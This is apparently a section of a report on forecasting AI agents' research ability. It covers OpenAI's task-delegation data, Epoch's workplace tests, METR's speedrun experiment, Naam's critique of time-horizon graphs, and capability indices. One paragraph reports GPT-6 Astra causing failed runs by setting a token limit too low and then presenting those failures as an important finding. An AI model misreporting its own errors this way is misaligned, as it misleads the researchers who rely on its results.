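OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides the most detailed data of this kind. It covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

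Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that involved writing the inference and serving code that runs finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

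Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks in October may have differed from those in March. OpenAI warned that this could explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). At the rates above, agents would succeed 52 percent of the time if researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring training runs and writing inference code. If four-fifths of the requests involved monitoring, agents would succeed 68 percent of the time without having improved at either task.

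A shift like this may well have happened. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI found that monitoring runs and giving technical help were among the uses that had grown most since January. But the same report describes researchers delegating more complex tasks over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Without a fixed set of tasks, it is hard to know which effect was larger.

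The September report also shows how much agents still relied on people to correct their course. Over the previous six months, researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If subtly wrong work is harder to judge, leaving out those cases would inflate the success rate.

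Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models as agents on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used Epoch's standards for its employees, divided into separate requirements. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

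One of the failures shows why better recovery in tests may not carry over to research. In a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of recognizing a mistake in its setup. A software test would probably have shown an error, but here the agent had to realize that it had caused the surprising result itself.

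The models' score of 65 percent may overstate how close they are to doing the job, because the requirements they miss may be the hardest. Even if all requirements were equally hard and independent, a model that met 65 percent of them would complete a task with ten requirements only about 1 percent of the time. It would need to meet about 93 percent of them to succeed half the time. So the share of acceptable work could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

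The test is small, and Epoch judged the work for its own purposes, so the exact scores would probably differ elsewhere. Epoch got a similar result when it repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard.

METR has also compared agents with people on a real project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500, mostly in working time, for each 1 percent gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimized heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and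 Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise.

METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person get equal results for the same money. Its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, so the agents could compete with people only on small budgets. Both the human costs and the estimates are very uncertain, and newer models may do better. People spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent that is good at fixing programs may still be bad at recognizing when a whole idea has failed and it should try another.

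### Naam's case against the graphs

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimated that the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes long inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for tools that failed.

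Naam compared these figures with horizons predicted from a general index of AI capability. The prediction for OpenAI was about nine hours, which was 33 times too long, and the prediction for Google was about six hours, which was 41 times too long. The horizon predicted by the original scenario in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too long. He also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

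The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as horizons on tests, they would lag by 15 months with a doubling every 89 days, or 32 months with a doubling every 197 days. The forecasts would be delayed but otherwise much the same. If real horizons are growing more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay will keep getting longer.

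Part of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR's times come from people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would count as two hours could then take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. A full tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam accepts that such a difference was expected but considers the remaining gap very large.

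The choice of success rate matters even more for the trend. Drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for March, with the tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes. The October figures give horizons of 2.2 hours and 16 minutes, respectively. The 50 percent horizon would have doubled in about five months, close to the pace of METR's trend since 2023, while the 80 percent horizon would have barely changed.

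This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points. The 80 percent horizons are also far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them, and rounding alone could change them by several minutes. The pattern still fits Naam's finding that progress has been slow at 80 percent success and OpenAI's finding that agents complete many more long tasks than before. Agents could get much better at long tasks and still fail some short ones because of unclear requests or broken tools.

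The 80 percent horizon is more relevant for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, and even that may be too low a standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly objects to METR's graph because a measure that requires only 50 percent success doesn't address reliability. But an agent that succeeds half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. The agent's value then depends on both its own ability and the researcher's ability to detect errors.

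Unaided success may also understate what agents can do alone. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong may step in before it has time to notice and fix the error. The task would then count as needing help, although the agent might have recovered. OpenAI's figures can't show how often this happens, so they don't measure self-recovery any more directly than METR's do.

### Whether past sources of progress will last

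The strongest reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems now help build their successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. They found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by the finding, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

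If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, even METR's fastest trend could underestimate future progress. Mowshowitz writes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. After the report, several forecasters brought their predictions forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

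Outsiders can't check much of this evidence because Anthropic redacted some of the most important parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that some of Anthropic's faster progress among public models came from catching up with competitors.

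Spending matters for forecasts because it can't multiply indefinitely. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. A company can speed up progress by moving a larger share of its computing power to this stage of training, but only until the stage takes up much of the budget. Further growth would then require a larger total budget or more efficient methods. AI systems could keep the trend going by improving those methods.

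Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and to better harnesses rather than to larger models. Harness changes have produced large gains in some tests, but some of those gains can't be repeated. For example, fixing a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning helps only once. New models have also improved a great deal in unchanged harnesses, so harnesses can't account for all the progress.

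Agents at OpenAI also use far more computation than before. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62 percent in a month. Some of this growth came from running more agents at once, and it isn't clear how much more computation went into each task. If agents succeed more often partly because they make more attempts or think for longer, success rates should rise more slowly once companies are unwilling to pay for more computation.

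Of the sources of progress in the earlier experiments, training has the best record. It works most easily where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and progress there can continue as long as companies can produce suitable problems and pay for the computation. It is harder to train models to choose research directions, because people may need months to find out whether a choice was good, and may still disagree. METR's November tests found a gap between coding and judgment, as we would expect if training has mainly improved performance on work that is easy to score.

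### Predicting agents' scores from general capability

Some forecasters first predict models' general capability, then use it to predict agents' scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its rating, which is based on people's preferences between models' answers, and then used the rating to predict its benchmark scores. They forecast that at the start of 2026, agents would solve 54 percent of SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup and 87 percent with the best available one.

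GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, solved 71.8 percent of tasks in the study of agent-written tests described earlier. That score is between the two forecasts, which is a reasonable result for predictions made about a year ahead, but the range was wide enough to fit quite different rates of progress. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for recent gains from longer thinking.

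The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam describes a rule of thumb that each five-point increase on the index corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Epoch has measured an increase of about 14 points a year among leading models since late 2024, which would mean the horizon doubles every 130 days. This is almost the same as METR's 131-day estimate for the 50 percent horizon. The rule comes from models that METR had already tested, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

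Under this rule, forecasts are very sensitive to how fast the index rises. At 14 points a year, the horizon would grow about sevenfold annually. At twice that pace, which is METR's estimate for progress inside Anthropic, it would grow nearly 50-fold. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That version uses different benchmarks, so its faster rise is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

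The index has been a worse guide to real work. The 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI comes from converting index scores with this rule. Hong reports that in Epoch's latest workplace test, the two models with the highest index scores still fell short of the employee standard. Most of the index's benchmarks use well-defined problems, so its scores can't show how well an agent will handle an unclear request or notice a flaw in its own experiment.

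*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Nobody has shown that one more point on a capability index always means the same increase in capability, in the way that one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. A steady rise in the index could therefore hide an acceleration in capability, and an apparent acceleration could come from how the index spaces its scores. Time horizons use familiar units, but going from one hour to two need not be the same improvement as going from one month to two.

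Forecasts of specific results avoid this problem. For example, someone could predict the date by which agents will complete 80 percent of a fixed set of eight-hour research tasks without help. If the testers also recorded the agents' errors, which ones the agents noticed and which ones they recovered from, they could find out which kind of progress had made the forecast right or wrong.
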